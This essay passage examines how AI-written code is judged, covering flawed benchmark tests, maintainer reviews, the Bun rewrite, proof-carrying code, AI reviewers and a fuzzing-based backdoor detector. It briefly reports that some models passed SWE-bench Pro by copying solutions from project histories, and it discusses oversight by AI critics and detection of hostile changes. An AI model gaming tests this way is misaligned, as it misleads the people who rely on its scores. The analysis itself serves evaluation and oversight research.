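Every test needs an input and the right answer for it. Inputs are easy to produce, and a server could run the club program's anniversary routine on every joining date of the past century in a few seconds. The answers are harder to produce because somebody has to know what the routine should return. A program can therefore pass its tests and still be wrong, either because nobody tried the input that it gets wrong or because an expected answer was wrong.

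Benchmarks for AI programmers give some idea of how often tests accept bad code or reject good code, because they score changes by tests alone. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The AI system receives the report and the old code, and writes a change without seeing the tests. To succeed, the change must pass the tests that failed before the original developers' fix and passed after it, as well as older tests that check that the rest of the program still works.

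OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one original fix added a function called "get_annotation", and its tests look for that name, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out, such as fixes for two other bugs that the developers had resolved at the same time.

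Those 82 problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed, even if the other 362 problems are all sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Three experts had vetted every problem and its tests when OpenAI assembled the set, but they missed these flaws. A project that relies on tests to judge code therefore still needs somebody to check that the tests are sound.

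Most of these flaws cause false rejections, which do less harm in a real project because contributors can usually read the tests and ask about them. A test that lets a bad change through is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to the error. OpenAI found such tests when it audited SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, and a process built on AI agents flagged 200. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable.

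In some of the broken tasks, the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, engineers most often named this as the problem, compared with 4.1% for the AI-based process, the largest difference between the two. If the engineers were right, the AI agents missed more than half of the tasks with weak tests.

An AI system can also pass a benchmark's tests without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. A maintainer might be happy with a copy of a good fix, but a high score obtained this way doesn't predict how the system will handle a new bug.

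### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to judge code changes that had already passed SWE-bench's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged, without being told which were which.

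The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes. Adjusting for that rate, METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Relative to the human-written changes, the AI models scored an average of 24 percentage points higher when graded by tests than when graded by maintainers. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported bug.

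METR also expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the AI system completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers these estimates less stable than its usual ones because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

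The AI systems had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old. Some later evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition that scores changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model in June 2026 reached 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest problems. That figure isn't comparable with METR's because Cognition selected those problems for difficulty. Stronger models have also appeared since.

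The maintainers' own verdicts are uncertain. They turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted. They couldn't run the usual checks, and standards may have risen since then. But on average they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many refusals probably reflected personal taste. A test that perfectly predicted one maintainer's decisions would still get some of another maintainer's decisions wrong.

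METR had the maintainers record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. The experiments on reviewers lacked this direct comparison, but METR's article doesn't report the results. METR's *Research Update* (2025) offers a rough substitute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. They estimated that the four would need 26 more minutes of human work on average. The tasks had taken the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so about a third of the work remained after the tests had passed. However, this is a rough estimate based on only four changes by an early-2025 model, and it covers the time needed to repair the code, not to judge it.

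### Half a million lines in eleven days

Tests worked much better for judging code when AI agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year.

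One engineer can't have read all of that closely, so something else must have done most of the checking. At the Turing Way's limit of 500 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines would take 1,071 hours, or about 97 hours a day for 11 days.

Much of it came from tests that people had written for the old version. According to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, 99.8% of those tests passed on the new version early in the project. Tests are unusually well suited to rewriting a program in another language, because the new version should do what the old one did. The old program therefore supplies the right answer for almost any input, and nobody has to write a specification first.

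The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, did some of the checking too. In a passage quoted by skybrian, Sumner explains that many of Bun's past bugs were mistakes in handling memory, such as using memory after releasing it. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects such code or cleans up automatically. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) adds that the work began with a written guide to the translation, an analysis of how long the program needs each piece of memory, and a trial run on three files. Willison (2026) mentions adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find faults.

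Sumner isn't neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. The existing tests also can't show whether the new version behaves differently in cases they don't cover. Still, this is the best example here of judging that kept up with AI-written code. It relied on tests that people had written over years, and nobody involved was trying to hide anything harmful in the code.

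Most changes are meant to alter what a program does, so matching the old version can't be the only test, but comparing the two versions can still help. Suppose the maintainer of the club program had run both on every member for the whole of 2023 and listed the differences. The list would have shown the new reminders the maintainer expected, along with new charges that nobody had asked for. Reading it might have taken five minutes, and the maintainer could have noticed the charges without knowing about the 1 March rule. The method works less well for a large new feature, because such a feature produces too many differences to read.

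### Proofs that travel with the code

A proof can cover every input, including those that nobody thought to test. In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the author of a program has to supply the proof. They were thinking of an operating system that runs small programs from users it has no reason to trust. It works as follows:

- The recipient publishes a rule, for example that a program may only read the memory assigned to it.
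- The author writes a program and a formal proof that this particular program obeys the rule.
- The recipient's computer works out from the program's text exactly what needs proving, and checks that every step of the proof follows from the ones before.
- If the proof holds, the recipient runs the program. Otherwise the recipient refuses it.

Finding the proof may take great effort, but checking it is routine, as with certificates for NP problems. The recipient doesn't need to know who the author is. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof is no longer valid for it or the altered program still obeys the rule. A hostile contributor can no more get a program that breaks the rule past the check than an honest one can, because nobody can write a valid proof of something false.

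The recipient still has to trust the checker and the machine it runs on. But the checker is a small program that stays the same between submissions, so experts can review it thoroughly once instead of reviewing every change. The rule also has to be correct, and it protects only against the harm it describes.

For the club program, the rule could again be that no member pays twice within 300 days. The twelve-line fix breaks this rule, so no valid proof exists. A contributor who tried to write one would have got stuck at the billing code and found the 1 March rule there. A proof has an advantage over reading the change because it must cover everything the rule depends on, including files the change doesn't touch. But somebody must prove the rule again whenever that code changes.

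Rust's compiler already does something similar on a smaller scale. Programmers write notes in the code about how long a piece of memory stays in use, and the compiler uses them to check that the program never accesses memory it has given back. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in passages marked "unsafe", so reviewers know where they still have to look.

Proofs about what a program does have been rare because writing them used to take experts much longer than writing the code. AI systems may change that. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave AI models formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof that a computer can check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but on only 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Newer models probably do better. However,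 the tasks are mostly short exercises with the specifications already written, and writing a specification for a billing system takes a lot of work.

### Letting an AI system find the flaw

AI reviewers can look for flaws without a formal specification. Jan Leike argues for using them because confirming a suspected bug is easier than finding it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk, he imagines one AI system that writes a whole program and a second that points to a faulty line and names an input the program handles incorrectly. He suggests repeating this step, so that people use assistants they can already check to help them judge work too hard to judge alone.

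He also proposes a way to measure whether this helps. Researchers put a flaw into some real answers, show people either the original or the flawed version, with or without an AI assistant, and count how often people find the flaw. His team had tried something similar with text summaries, and people who read AI-written criticism found more flaws. In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model that caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

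Leike acknowledged that a person can confirm every bug the assistant reports and still miss others. He also acknowledged that proving a bug exists may take a complicated test, which somebody then has to check for bugs too. And he didn't know how people could tell when to trust an assistant on a task they can't judge themselves.

Most of the reports that curl received from Anthropic's scanning service described real problems, but that doesn't show how many problems the service missed.

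### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI reviewers block dangerous changes and whether they name the actual danger. In one example, a change let users resume a paused task by sending its ID, but the program never checked that the task belonged to the user's own project. One user could therefore take over another's task. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked the change over an unrelated concern about how a web page displayed a secret. A maintainer who fixed that concern and then merged the change would still have let the vulnerability in.

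The researchers compared CodeRabbit with their own tool, PRGuard, on 31 changes with a known vulnerability. PRGuard collects related code from the rest of the program, proposes a possible vulnerability, and then checks the proposal against the code in a separate step. The table shows the results when PRGuard used the AI model DeepSeek.

| Kind of vulnerability | Changes | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named it | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named it |
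|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the code does something unsafe | 17 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| the code lacks a check it needs | 14 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| all | 31 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 16 |

So a third of CodeRabbit's blocks were for the wrong reason. Most of these involved missing checks, which are hard to notice because there is no faulty line to see. Similarly, the engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro noticed missing tests more often than the AI agents did. CodeRabbit also failed to name any of the seven vulnerabilities whose evidence lay outside the changed files. The evidence for the double charge in the club program also lies outside the changed files, although the double charge isn't a security flaw.

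The comparison is less favourable to PRGuard than the totals suggest. An earlier run of PRGuard, using a different AI model, had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. On the other 19, each tool named 12 vulnerabilities, while CodeRabbit blocked 14 changes and PRGuard blocked 12. PRGuard's whole lead in naming vulnerabilities therefore comes from the cases it had found earlier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't claim that their tool is better in general.

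More context seems to help AI reviewers, but even unlimited context doesn't solve the problem. When PRGuard's models saw only the changed lines, they blocked at most one of 12 changes that lacked a needed check. With the full tool, they blocked five or six. The researchers also let a commercial AI agent search the whole program freely on a few selected cases. For three vulnerabilities, the evidence was in a comparable part of the program that had no direct connection to the change. The agent reviewed each of these twice and blocked the change in four of the six runs, but never named the vulnerability.

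PRGuard also wrongly blocked some sound changes, four of 50 with one AI model and five with the other. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six sound changes it reviewed, but six is too few to conclude much. PRGuard's verdict differed between two runs of the same review in up to a quarter of cases.

The researchers narrowed about 890 past changes from real projects down to about 80, and PRGuard blocked 19 of those. They confirmed 14 of the 19 by reading the code and demonstrated 12 with a working attack in a test setting. That is an impressive result, since people had merged these vulnerabilities without noticing them. But nobody knows how many vulnerabilities PRGuard missed, and a smaller share of its alarms would probably be real if it reviewed every change.

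The study calls these changes malicious because a reviewer can't infer the author's intent and has to treat what the author supplies as untrusted. But most of the vulnerabilities come from honest developers' incomplete fixes or from real security fixes that the researchers partly undid. Nobody designed them to escape notice, so a hostile contributor's change would probably be harder to catch.

### Watching what a new version does

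Another way to look for hostile changes is to run the program instead of reading it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in each new change or release. Participants in the practitioners' meetings suggested checking what a change newly allows a program to do, and Lily partly automates that check.

Lily runs the new version for ten minutes on many automatically varied inputs, a technique called fuzzing. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if the combination of requests differs from everything the new version does on a stock of inputs from earlier runs, and the old version did not behave that way on the same input. The first condition rules out ordinary new features, and the second rules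 out oddities that were already there.

The researchers tested Lily on 13 changes with a backdoor and 432 safe ones, and on 50 releases of each kind. Some of the backdoors were real and others were made for research.

| What Lily examined | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| single changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |

Kokkonis and colleagues think that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, which don't include the XZ Utils backdoor. Lily's alarms point the maintainer to fewer than a dozen lines, even in releases that change millions of lines, so confirming a suspicion takes little work, as Leike hoped.

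The low rate of false alarms matters because hostile changes are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes are hostile. PRGuard with DeepSeek caught 71% of the hostile changes in its test cases and wrongly blocked 8% of the others. At those rates, it would raise about 800 false alarms and seven real ones. If each alarm took 20 minutes to check, maintainers would spend about 270 hours, or 38 hours for every hostile change they caught. At Lily's rates, they would face 20 false alarms and nine real ones, which would take about ten hours. The 8% may be too high for ordinary work, because it comes from tests on security fixes, which a cautious tool is more likely to block.

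Under the cost model, even 270 hours would be justified, since each hostile change could cost 5,000,000. But a maintainer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may not read the next alarm very carefully.

Lily achieves its low rate by looking for only one kind of harm. A change that charges members twice makes the same kinds of request to the operating system as one that charges them once, so Lily would not detect the double charge. It also doesn't look for backdoors that were already in the program before the project started using it. Thirteen changes are also a small sample for estimating a detection rate. The researchers also studied evasion and concluded that it was possible but would take substantial effort, might not work, and would expose the attackers more.

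### How good the checks would have to be

The cost model roughly estimates when automated checks would make judging as quick as AI writing. For the good-faith contributor's change, a check that removes 70% of defects before the maintainer starts to read shortens the best review time from 69 minutes to about 33. The check must remove about 88% to shorten it to six minutes, the time an AI system needs to write the change. If it removes 90% or more, the maintainer does best to merge without reading.

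The threshold for a stranger's change is also about 90%, but the check must catch that share of flaws designed to escape notice. If it catches 71%, the best review time is still about 5.3 hours, compared with 11.5 hours without the check.

Combining checks might get a project past 90%. As with human reviewers, the gain depends on how often the checks miss the same defects. If two AI reviewers each catch 70% of defects and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%, and the maintainer can stop reading. If they miss the same defects, the maintainer still needs the 33 minutes.

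An AI writer and an AI reviewer probably miss some of the same defects. If an AI system reviews its own change and fixes what it finds before submitting, the defects that remain are mostly ones it couldn't recognise. A second copy of the same system may then find very few of them, even if it does well in a test with planted flaws. The same problem arises when one author writes both the code and the tests, as the contributor to the club program did. She believed that returning 28 February was all the fix needed, and her test checked for exactly that.

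Using different kinds of reviewers should reduce the overlap in what they miss. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers and AI agents agreed about the type of flaw in 74% of cases, and the engineers caught weak tests that the agents had missed. A proof, a comparison of old and new behaviour, and a tool such as Lily each cover different things, so each may find what the others miss. But each added check brings its own false alarms. If five independent checks each wrongly stop 8% of sound changes, about a third of those changes need a person's attention.

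Part of the maintainer's work is deciding what the program should be or do, rather than finding defects. When Bun's new version passed 99.8% of the tests, Sumner still said there was a very high chance that he would throw it away. The tests could show that the new version worked, but he had to decide whether Bun should become a Rust program. In the club program, somebody had to choose between 28 February and 1 March. An AI reviewer could have found the clubs' rules and drafted the question, but if the rules didn't cover the case, the clubs would have had to answer it.
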